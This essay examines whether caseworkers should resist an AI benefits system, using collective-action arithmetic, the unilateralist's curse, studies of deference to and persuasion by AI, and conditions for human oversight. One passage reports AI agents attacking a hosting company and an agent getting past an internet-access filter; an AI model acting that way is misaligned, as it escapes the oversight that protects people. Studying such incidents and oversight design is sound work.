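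According to Lim, most people saw no injustice in excluding women from the vote. In 1875 the Supreme Court agreed that women were citizens but denied that citizenship included a right to vote. The usual conception of equality covered such things as owning land and going to court, and most people believed that women were naturally unsuited to politics. Because the usual conception permitted this exclusion, a duty to resist the exclusion had to come from the broader conception the suffragists were arguing for.

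Lim denies only that shared ideas about equality could have been the source of any duty Anthony had to resist. He does not claim that she had no such duty, or that it was right to deny women the vote. A follower of Delmas could reply that a natural duty of justice binds people whatever their society believes. If so, the duty could have existed despite Lim's objection, but the suffragists still had to persuade people who did not recognise it.

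The same difficulty could arise in the benefits office. If its rules entitle every claimant to an explanation and the system gives none, Lena can ask her colleagues to uphold a standard they already accept. But if almost everyone there thinks a decision is fair as long as the software applies the same formula to every claim, getting the 39 colleagues she needs will take longer, because she must first convince people that a consistently applied formula can still be unfair.

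### Does one refusal make a difference?

Even if the staff ought to halt the system, Lena can contribute only one refusal. If 40 or more colleagues refuse, the system will halt without her, and if fewer than 39 do, it will keep running whatever she does. Her refusal is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome, only if exactly 39 others refuse.

The commuters could use this thought as an excuse. As Schwenkenbecher points out, each can correctly say that she is unlikely to make the difference and that somebody else could make up for her absence. If they all reason like this, the man under the train dies.

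Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that a small chance of making a large difference may be enough. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average she adds one chicken to the shop's orders. Similarly, suppose Lena doesn't know how many refusals would halt the system, and every number from one to 60 is equally likely. However many colleagues refuse, her refusal has a one in 60 chance of deciding whether the system halts. With 400 households at stake, the expected benefit is almost seven households.

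But Lena knows that it takes 40. Suppose each of the other 59 refuses with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. To find her chance of being pivotal, we multiply the number of ways to choose 39 colleagues out of 59 by the probability that those 39 refuse and the other 20 sign:

C(59, 39) × 0.6³⁹ × 0.4²⁰ ≈ 0.068.

Here C(59, 39) is the number of ways to choose the 39. So she is pivotal about 6.8% of the time, and 0.068 × 400 is about 27 households. There is about a 79% chance that too few people refuse even if she joins them, and about a 14% chance that enough refuse without her.

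The result depends heavily on how likely her colleagues are to refuse.

| Probability that each colleague refuses | Chance that Lena is pivotal | Expected benefit in households |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6.8% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 8.9% | 35 |
| 0.9 | about one in two million | practically zero |

Lena's refusal is most likely to make the difference when she can expect about 39 others to refuse. It is almost certainly futile if each colleague has a 0.1 chance of refusing, and almost certainly unnecessary if that chance is 0.9. Kagan's argument gives her little reason to refuse in either case, even though in the second the staff are about to halt the system.

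Julia Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to look only at the chance of making the difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she discusses Parfit's case in which many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply thirsty men in a desert. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of the men, but the people who pour are surely helping them. According to Nefsky, an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still not happen, at least partly because too few people do the same.

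When each colleague refuses with probability 0.6, Lena's refusal meets both conditions. Suppose 45 people refuse, including her. None of them was pivotal, since the system would have halted with 44 refusals. But it halted because people refused, and it would be strange to say that none of them helped. If 45 others had already refused and would certainly not back down, however, her refusal could no longer help. She would then need a different reason to refuse, such as not wanting to be complicit.

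Schwenkenbecher also thinks that people can have reason to contribute when they are unlikely to decide the outcome, but she explains it differently. She draws on Christopher Woodard, who holds that the goodness of what a group could do gives each member a reason to do her part, even if doing it doesn't make the good result more likely.

Nefsky seems to be right that Lena can help without being pivotal, but Kagan's calculation is more useful than Nefsky's account for deciding how much Lena should sacrifice. At 0.1 it is still barely possible that 39 colleagues will join her, so her refusal could help in Nefsky's sense, yet it would be odd to give up a career for such a remote possibility. On Kagan's calculation, an expected 27 households are reason enough to refuse if refusing means only an awkward conversation, but Lena has more to think about if she would lose her job.

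### Refusing where others can see it

The calculation assumed that Lena's refusal doesn't affect whether others refuse. That may be roughly true if she quietly leaves her letters in a drawer, but if she tells the whole office, some undecided people may join her.

Suppose that by refusing openly, Lena raises each colleague's probability of refusing from 0.6 to 0.65. The chance of 40 refusals would be about 14% if she signed as usual, 21% if she refused secretly, and 49% if she refused openly. Compared with signing, an open refusal is worth about 140 households and a secret one 27, so most of the value of refusing openly comes from its effect on what other people do. If the probability started at only 0.1, a small increase would achieve practically nothing, and Lena would have to persuade a lot of people first.

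Treating the 59 decisions as independent is also unrealistic, because the caseworkers have the same manager, read the same memos and talk to one another at lunch. Suppose they also belong to a union, and each colleague will refuse with probability 0.9 if the union supports refusal and 0.3 if it opposes it. If support and opposition are equally likely, the average probability of refusal is still 0.6. But Lena's chance of being pivotal drops from 6.8% to about one in four million, because there will almost certainly be far too many refusals or far too few.

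Lena would therefore do much more good by influencing the union than by adding one more refusal. If speaking at its meeting raised the chance of support from 50% to 55%, the expected benefit would be about 20 households. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that when people could do more good together than separately, each has a duty to signal willingness to coordinate. In cases like this, that duty may matter more than the duty to refuse.

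Anthony's vote shows how a visible act may spread. She went to the registration office with her sisters, argued with the officials and got them to register her. Almost 50 other women then registered, though some may have planned to anyway. On election day officials turned most of them away, but Anthony and 14 others voted. The authorities later arrested the women who had voted, along with the election officials. Similarly, Lena's managers can see an open refusal as easily as her colleagues can, and the first person to refuse is the easiest to punish.

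A conditional pledge would reduce that danger. Each caseworker could promise to stop signing once 40 people have made the same promise, so nobody would have to refuse alone or wait for someone else to refuse first. Collins doubts that conditional promises between people amount to a decision by the group, but that hardly matters to the households if 40 caseworkers keep their promises. Visible refusals can also spread mistakes if the person who starts them is wrong about the AI.

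### An open letter and a resignation

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signers. Hardly any of them can have thought that one more name would be decisive. But the letter certainly made the number of signers public, so someone who shared its concerns but thought she was almost alone could now see that she wasn't. Because an open letter does not oblige any company to act, any further effect depended on other people's decisions.

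On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI, a news agency, reported that month that Amodei called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. The essay's title is so similar to the letter's that Amodei may well have had the letter in mind, but that would not show that the letter changed what either company did.

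There were other reasons for caution that summer. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that month that the pause came after an agent got past a filter on its internet access. That incident explains the pause more directly than the letter does. To credit the letter with any of these decisions, we would want evidence from the people who made them, such as a record of a meeting where the letter changed someone's mind.

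Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested, so he presumably gave up money. Because he resigned, Anthropic lost his work and the press reported his warning. Amodei's essay appeared within about a week, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the resignation prompted it, since Amodei may already have been writing it.

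Coxon resigned alone. A resignation becomes part of a joint effort only if other people respond to it, for example by refusing to do the work of the person who left. If Lena resigns, the office has one fewer person to countersign letters, so at first her resignation does as much to halt the system as a refusal would. But if her managers give her job to someone who signs everything, the caseworkers still need 40 refusals and can no longer count on hers.

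## The view that a person should hold back because she may be wrong

If Lena and 39 colleagues halt the system, the office will go back to paying the 400 households, which is good only if the households are entitled to the money. The AI has compared 9,400 claims with one another, and Lena has read perhaps 50 of the files. If the 400 claims come from a fraud ring, she will have talked 39 people into paying criminals, and she may have felt just as sure as she would if the claims were genuine.

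So perhaps Lena should leave the system alone, at least until she knows more. Unlike the no-duty view, this answer would apply even if she could stop the AI by pressing a button. It would apply more strongly in that case, because she could do more harm by mistake.

### Montaigne and Hume on resisting a government

Mower (2018), in *Risks for Angels*, reconstructs a general argument for restraint from Michel de Montaigne, a sixteenth-century French essayist, and David Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Montaigne thought it took "a lot of self-love and presumption" to overthrow the public peace for the sake of one's own opinions. Both men cared about justice, and Hume said that people have a right to resist, though he thought no rule could specify when they should use it. But Mower reads them as denying that anyone has a duty to resist, where resisting means trying to coerce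 an established government.

If the duty to resist comes from the good that resistance does, Hume holds that this good must be "so great and so evident as to justify the action", and there are reasons to doubt that it is either. People get their expectations of one another, and even their sense of justice, from the customs they live under, so anyone who breaks up those customs does a good deal of harm even before any fighting starts. We also see present troubles in detail but a better future only in outline, so we overlook its drawbacks. And experience is a poor guide to what will happen. Montaigne opens his *Essays* by asking how to soften the heart of someone who has us at his mercy, and finds that submission and defiance each sometimes work and sometimes fail.

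The duty to resist might not depend on results. Montaigne denies that it comes from natural law, because he can't find a single law that every nation accepts. Hume argues that reason alone can't move us to act. He thinks our moral sense grows up around existing institutions and normally approves of allegiance to them. If so, a duty to resist would require us to overthrow our existing duties.

This last part of the argument is the weakest. Nations may disagree about a moral law because some are wrong about it. People can also use a sense of justice they learned from an institution to condemn what that institution does. Lena's office taught her that entitled claimants get paid, and she is appealing to that rule.

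The doubts about results are more serious, but they are mainly doubts about upheaval, and a letter to the ombudsman coerces nobody. They also count against whoever brought in the AI. By old custom, a caseworker in Lena's office decided each claim, and the managers who ended that custom chose a future they could predict only in outline. Montaigne found "the oldest and best-known evil" more bearable than a new one, which here is a reason to keep the caseworkers. If the system had run for 20 years and everyone had arranged their lives around it, his caution would favour the system. Mower himself concludes only that people should be extremely careful before they resist.

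### How often would Lena be right?

Whether it is presumptuous of Lena to back her own opinion depends on how reliable she is compared with the AI. Suppose the question is whether a household is entitled to its payment, yes or no. The AI answers correctly 95% of the time and Lena 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- The AI is right and Lena is wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
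- Lena is right and the AI is wrong: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

So they disagree in 23% of cases, and Lena is right in 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%, of those, even though she is right 80% of the time overall.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and fewer than a third of those overrides were justified. People who overrule an AI that is usually right may well be wrong more often than not.

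If Lena accepts the 17% figure, she no longer believes that the AI is acting wrongly, so strictly speaking she is no longer an objector. But she may still have a duty to act, because what she ought to do on her evidence depends on the stakes as well as the odds. The AI is 4.75 times as likely to be right as she is, so, roughly, an act is worth doing when its benefit if she is right is more than 4.75 times its harm if she is wrong.

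A report passes this test easily. The same rule stopped all 400 payments, so we can treat the cases as one question. A report would take up a few days of a reviewer's time if Lena is wrong, and would let 400 households pay their rent if she is right. Sabotage fails the test. Falsifying the 400 files to make the system pay would help the same households if she was right. But if she was wrong, the office would pay 400 claims it shouldn't, and nobody could rely on the records that would have exposed the mistake. That harm looks about as large as the good, so a 17% chance of being right is nowhere near enough, even before we ask what she may do to other people.

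### When the 17% figure is wrong

If the AI is right 95% of the time and Lena 80%, she would be right in at most 20% of their disagreements, even without the assumption that their mistakes are independent. She would reach 20% if they never made a mistake about the same case. If she shared all of the AI's mistakes, she would never be right when they disagreed.

It matters much more whether the AI is 95% accurate about the cases in dispute. The office pays 9,000 households correctly. If all 400 stops were mistakes, the system would still be right about 9,000 of 9,400 claims, or 95.7%. So Lena can learn almost nothing about the 400 from its overall accuracy. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time about people with irregular earnings, while she is still right 80% of the time. Then she is right in 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, of their disagreements about such people.

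The AI may also have an aim other than getting the answer right, and even a modest suspicion of this can greatly change how much weight its decision deserves. Perhaps the ministry asked the supplier to cut spending, and there is a 10% chance that the system would have stopped these payments whether or not the households were entitled to them. Assume that stopping and paying are equally likely to be right before anyone looks at the files. If the office ought to pay, the chance that the AI stops the payments and Lena objects is (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.116. If it ought not to pay, the chance is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.191. The probability that Lena is right is therefore 0.116 / 0.307, or about 38%. If the chance that the system would have stopped the payments regardless is 30%, the probability that she is right rises to about 58%.

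### The unilateralist's curse

Even if Lena rarely makes mistakes, she has another reason for caution when many other people could do the same thing. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, thinking they would do little harm there. Many other people could have imported rabbits earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

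*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to be too optimistic. Honest mistakes are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. The name comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winning bidder may have paid too much.

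If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the system in Lena's office is harmless, and each of the 60 caseworkers has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning it:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

There is about a 95% chance that at least one caseworker will condemn a harmless system, and on average three will. If each caseworker can send the claim files to a newspaper, and all who condemn the system do so, the files will almost certainly be leaked.

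So the fact that someone objects is almost no evidence that anything is wrong, but the number of people who object is much better evidence. If the system is harmful and each caseworker has an 80% chance of noticing, about 48 of them should object instead of three. Lena can find out roughly how many object by asking.

The curse is also much less dangerous when an act needs many people. On the same assumptions, the chance that 40 caseworkers would condemn a harmless system is practically zero, so requiring 40 refusals protects the office from honest mistakes. But this works only if the caseworkers judge independently. If they have all read the same misleading memo or listened to Lena at the same meeting, all 60 may be wrong together.

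Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block something good. In a Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he has to stay. If the benefits office needed all 60 signatures to run a harmless system, it would hardly ever run it.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which tells people in such situations to act alone less often. People can pool their information before anyone acts. If that isn't possible, each can assume she is the most enthusiastic person in the group and ask what the act would be worth in that case. Their model measures value in units of the typical size of a mistake. If only one person could act, she should do so if the act seems to have any positive value. If two people could act, each should do so only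 if it seems to be worth at least 0.54, and if four could, only if it seems to be worth at least 1.

People can also keep their own opinion while leaving the decision to the group ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though Bostrom and colleagues prefer to rely on existing institutions or a majority vote. If nobody can communicate, each person can imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause lasted until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

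These remedies would stop Lena from sending the files to a newspaper on her own, but not from calling a meeting or asking for a review. The managers need them too, because if 20 benefits offices considered the software and only Lena's bought it, her office may have been the one that overestimated it most.

The best-known objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. But they concede it is not at all clear that conformity would have made history go better. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's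 "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession.

Including outsiders only partly solves the problem in Lena's case, because the households would vote to restore the payments even if the AI was right. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. This may well be true of Lena's office. If a caseworker can lose her job for objecting, most of the three who are mistaken will keep quiet anyway, and so will many of the 48 who are not, so more conformity could do more harm than good.

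### Deferring to a machine about right and wrong

The AI might well have more information than Lena about whether the households are entitled to their money. But she may accept all its facts and still object. Suppose the AI finds that a man earned £300 in March and reported it a week late. Lena agrees that he did, but she thinks it is unfair that the AI's rule takes away his rent money for it.

A system that is excellent at finding unreported earnings may not be good at judging whether penalties are fair. We can check its findings on earnings against payslips, but there is no agreed list of right answers about fairness. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could know that it was right about penalties 95% of the time.

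Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer on moral questions at all. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reviews the dispute. If a physicist tells us there are more than four phases of matter, it is sensible to believe her without checking. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so. Alison Hills and Robert Howell argue that moral deference limits our moral growth, and Howell and Roger Crisp argue that it is unvirtuous. Others, including Julian Savulescu, care more about whether people reach good decisions, and think an artificial adviser could help by correcting their biases.

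The objections about growth and virtue seem weak when a mistake would harm other people. If the AI did judge fairness better than Lena, it would be self-indulgent of her to let families lose their homes so that she could develop her moral understanding. A better reason not to defer is that she can't tell whether the AI's judgment is better than hers.

Lena can still listen to the AI. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from considering the adviser's reasons. If a friend reminds you that your ride to work is flat and paved, you can see for yourself that you don't need a mountain bike, even if you don't trust his taste in bikes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a middle position, that we should weigh an AI's output with the rest of our evidence rather than let it replace our own judgment. So the AI's decision might make Lena look again at the late report. But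 if the AI gives no reason why a week's delay should cost a man his rent money, she has very little to help her judge whether that is fair.

### Do people weigh the reasons?

Landes and colleagues tested whether people treat AI moral advice in this way. They gave 189 people advice about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an uncle a laptop for the agreed $200 after finding it would fetch $300 online. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice swayed both groups about equally.

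In their next study, 490 people first talked to an AI that gave either sensible or useless advice. The useless advice included telling one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. The AI then gave everyone a competent paragraph about a dilemma. People's judgments moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the quality of the earlier advice made no difference.

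This could mean that people were considering the reasons they were given. But in a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although patently absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with advice if it seems good enough. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports instead that moral recommendations with reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while unexplained recommendations influenced them less. It is not yet clear how much the reasons matter.

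Experience seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions. When an AI suggested the wrong answer without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay people about 76%. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task, and from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts. Those two tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but Lena's years in the office probably make her somewhat less likely to be misled.

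In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice also led participants to nearly stop suspending judgment, although most of the advice was wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly solved the problem. This matters for the view that Lena should hold back, because holding back requires her to remain unsure, and participants became sure of wrong answers.

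### Why a change of mind may be weak evidence

It seems natural for Lena to ask the AI why it stopped the payments. If the AI convinces her that it was right to stop them, has she learned that it was right?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. The AI was right in the first four discussions with some students and wrong in all four with others. On the fifth question, the AI always disagreed with the student.

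In an experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every discussion. The AI that had always been right won the fifth argument 95% of the time, and the AI that had always been wrong won it 61% of the time. With another 128 students, who did not see the correct answers, the two AIs won 90% and 89% of the time, respectively.

Those students had been unsure about the fifth question to begin with. In a later experiment, each student had already answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average. When they received no feedback, an AI that had been wrong throughout still persuaded 48% of them to abandon the right answer.

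We can work out how strong a person's agreement with an AI is as evidence that the AI is right by comparing how often people agree with it when it is right and when it is wrong. For the last column, we assume that the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone agreed with it.

| Experiment | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Chance that it was right, given agreement |
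|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one interface | 68% | 56% | 55% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a richer interface | 77% | 65% | 55% |
| Jones and colleagues, opening question, which students felt sure about | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| Jones and colleagues, fifth question with feedback, which students felt unsure about | 76% | 82% | 48% |

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar result. People who saw a model's two likeliest answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If the AI was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, a person's adopting its suggestion would raise the chance that it was right to only 56%. So a change of mind is slight evidence that the AI is right if Lena knows the subject well, and may be no evidence if she was unsure to begin with.

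The same figures make it harder to learn anything by counting objectors. If 60 caseworkers behaved like the people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, we would expect 26 to object if the AI was wrong and 19 if it was right, or 21 and 14 with the richer interface. The gap is seven in both cases, much smaller than the gap between 48 and three. If 20 of Lena's colleagues object, she will not be able to tell from that number whether the AI is wrong.

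Lena would also be talking to an unusually good debater. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set AI systems against 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the British policy questions for the conversations, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved listeners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

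The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the advantage disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

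The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text messages with strangers, and the effects mostly faded. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A caseworker who cares about 400 families may be harder to persuade. But the rent is due on Friday, so she can't wait ten months to see whether she still agrees with the AI.

An AI that can produce 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may convince Lena whether or not it is right, because she can't check the claims as fast as it makes them. Her change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the AI could convince her only when it was right. The claims may still be good evidence once she has checked them. She could pick the three that persuaded her most and look them up in the files. She could also open a new conversation and ask the AI to argue that the payments should continue. If it convinces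 her of that too, its skill at arguing may explain why she changed her mind the first time.

Finding out afterwards who had been right helped the students, and Lena may be able to find out too. If 30 of the first 40 households to appeal have won, that gives her a much better reason to trust her objection than her own confidence does. If 38 have lost, she should probably drop it.

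## What human oversight requires of a person who cannot stop the system

Suppose Lena's managers make her the system's human overseer. Her job is now to monitor its decisions and intervene when it goes wrong. As a caseworker, she could hold back if she doubted her judgment about the 400 households. As an overseer, she has to look into those doubts, because much of her job is finding out whether the system is right.

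People in certain roles often have duties that others lack. A swimmer who notices a child in difficulty ought to help if she safely can, but only a lifeguard has to keep watching the water when nobody is in difficulty. Michael Hardimon, in "Role Obligations" (1994), defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and whose content comes from the role's purpose. A. John Simmons replied in 1996 that a role has no moral force of its own. A burglars' lookout has a clear function but no duty to keep a good lookout. According to Simmons, any duty to carry out a role must come from something other than the role, such as the person's consent.

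We don't have to settle this in Lena's case, because she agreed to do the job and other people rely on her to do it, and both are ordinary sources of duty. When a beach has a lifeguard, parents read their books and strong swimmers stop looking out for strangers. Lena's post may likewise lead the other 59 caseworkers to check their letters less carefully, and the minister to tell parliament that a human being is watching the system. If Lena then does nothing, the households may be worse off than if the post had never existed.

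Several of her new duties don't require the power to stop the system, so they are compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can". She must review the system's decisions and record what she finds. She must report serious mistakes to someone who can correct them, and keep reporting them if the first person does nothing. If office procedure requires her to certify that the system is working properly, she must refuse when it isn't.

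Lena must also say so if she can't do the job. A lifeguard who can't swim should tell the council before the beach opens, and watching the water attentively all summer doesn't excuse her silence. Lena's managers may find it convenient if she never mentions that she can't intervene, but as long as she keeps quiet, everyone who relies on her is counting on an intervention she can't make.

A written record can be useful years later. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt averaged people's annual income over the year, and so demanded money from welfare claimants with irregular earnings who owed nothing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in writing in 2017 that the debts were wrong. The scheme continued, but her warnings later became evidence at a royal commission.

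### Private persons and lesser officials

The idea that an official may have to resist when a private person need not is old. Sixteenth-century Protestants, many of whom lived under hostile Catholic rulers, had to decide who could resist a tyrant. John Calvin thought that private people should obey, or suffer the punishment for refusing to do wrong. But he thought that officials appointed to restrain kings, as the tribunes once restrained the Roman consuls, betrayed the people if they ignored a king's abuses. In the 1570s his successor Theodore Beza argued that nobles and city magistrates could even use force against a lawful king who had become a tyrant, because they owed loyalty to the kingdom and not just to him.

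Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, apply this tradition to the algorithms that governments use to allocate welfare or process immigration claims. They think these systems exercise public power, so the people subject to them must authorise them through representative institutions. Local bodies such as tenant councils should be able to reject a system within their own domain. Individuals may refuse to submit to one that intrudes on their conscience, and they can do so once there is a credible threat of harm.

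This gives private persons a larger role than Calvin or Beza did. But Mei and Broyde have lawful refusal in mind, whereas the earlier writers were worried about civil war. The case for letting only a few people start a war doesn't extend to writing to the ombudsman, so the old doctrine gives an ordinary caseworker no reason to think that the 400 households are none of her business.

The doctrine is more helpful about Lena's new post. If she is there to restrain the system on the households' behalf, looking away would be a betrayal and not just a missed chance to do good. A Roman tribune could veto a consul's decision, but Lena may have no such power. If she doesn't, she can't betray the households by failing to use it, though she could still betray them by letting them think she has it.

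Beza made an exception for usurpers. Even private persons could resist a usurper, because nobody had given the usurper authority. Some AI systems may resemble a usurper more than a bad king. Mei and Broyde complain that agencies routinely deploy algorithms without approval from a legislature. If the system reached Lena's office that way, her managers can't answer her objections, or anyone else's, simply by appealing to its lawful authority.

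*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives a further reason to care about officials like Lena. Older ways of governing unintentionally left people some room to resist, and automated rule can remove it. If software replaces 60 caseworkers who might have refused, an overseer with real power restores one person who can refuse.

### The four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

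Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This doesn't always require a stop button. If an AI tool scores university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a score and report the problem to the supplier. But someone who can only watch lacks causal power, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which look real but have no effect, like a stop button that isn't connected to anything.

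Suppose Lena's screen has a button marked "Refer for review". If a reviewer reads each referral within two days and can restart the payment, the button gives her causal power. If referrals go into a queue that nobody opens, it is a pseudo-option. If the button works but her manager sighs whenever she presses it, the option is real but unattractive. She could find out which kind of button she has by asking what happened to the last 20 referrals.

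Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. If Lena sees only a name, a decision and the words "earnings discrepancy", she can't tell whether the system has misread someone's payslips. She needs the payslips and enough time to read them. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, so she can do 28 in a seven-hour day. Checking all 9,400 claims would take her about 336 working days. Checking only the 400 stopped payments would cut that to just over 14, but on Friday she would still have most of them left.

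Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. An exhausted or bored person may lack it. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. If Lena has approved 300 correct decisions in a row and doesn't take in the 301st, the fault may lie with whoever designed a job that people can't do.

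Finally, she must want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. That would be harder for Lena if her bonus depended on how many letters she cleared. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid overriding a system when they know they will have to file a report about it. If Lena has to write 300 words to restart a payment and nothing to confirm that it should stop, her office has made it much easier to stop a payment wrongly than to restart one wrongly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that overriding must not harm the careers of people whose managers judge them on throughput.

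According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So if Lena has no power over the stopped payments, she isn't responsible for preventing them, whatever her contract says. She can be responsible for other things, such as whether anyone above her knows that the system misreads irregular earnings.

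All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They also define effectiveness for a single person, although several people may share the work. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the person who assesses applicants can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge them herself, but only two other layers of staff can switch the evaluation off. Staff in different layers warn one another. So Lena doesn't need a stop button as long as her warnings quickly reach someone who has one and is willing to use it.

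### Taking the blame

If the system goes badly wrong, journalists will ask who was overseeing it and learn that it was Lena. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Such a person is called a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

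Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators relied on readings from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they hadn't designed the control room or decided to keep the reactor running for weeks with a filter that management knew was causing trouble.

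Her other examples include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. This case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because the driver had causal power and didn't use it. She had a working brake, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Uber had also given one person the task of watching a car drive itself for hours, the kind of task Sterz and colleagues think a normal person may be unable to do. It seems fair to blame her for looking at her phone, but not for the whole accident.

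Overseers may notice that they have no real control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than those who had one. This result shows how people see their own part in an accident, but the public may see it differently. So even if Lena knows she can do nothing, she would be wise to record what she asks for and who refuses it at the time.

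Sometimes an institution leaves nobody responsible for a system's decisions. India uses a biometric identity system called Aadhaar to check who may collect subsidised food, and it has denied rations to people who were entitled to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a ration shop where no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for a denial. Naming the shopkeeper as overseer wouldn't have solved the problem, because someone who can neither understand nor change a system isn't effectively responsible for it, even if they are officially in charge of it.

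### Do overseers catch mistakes?

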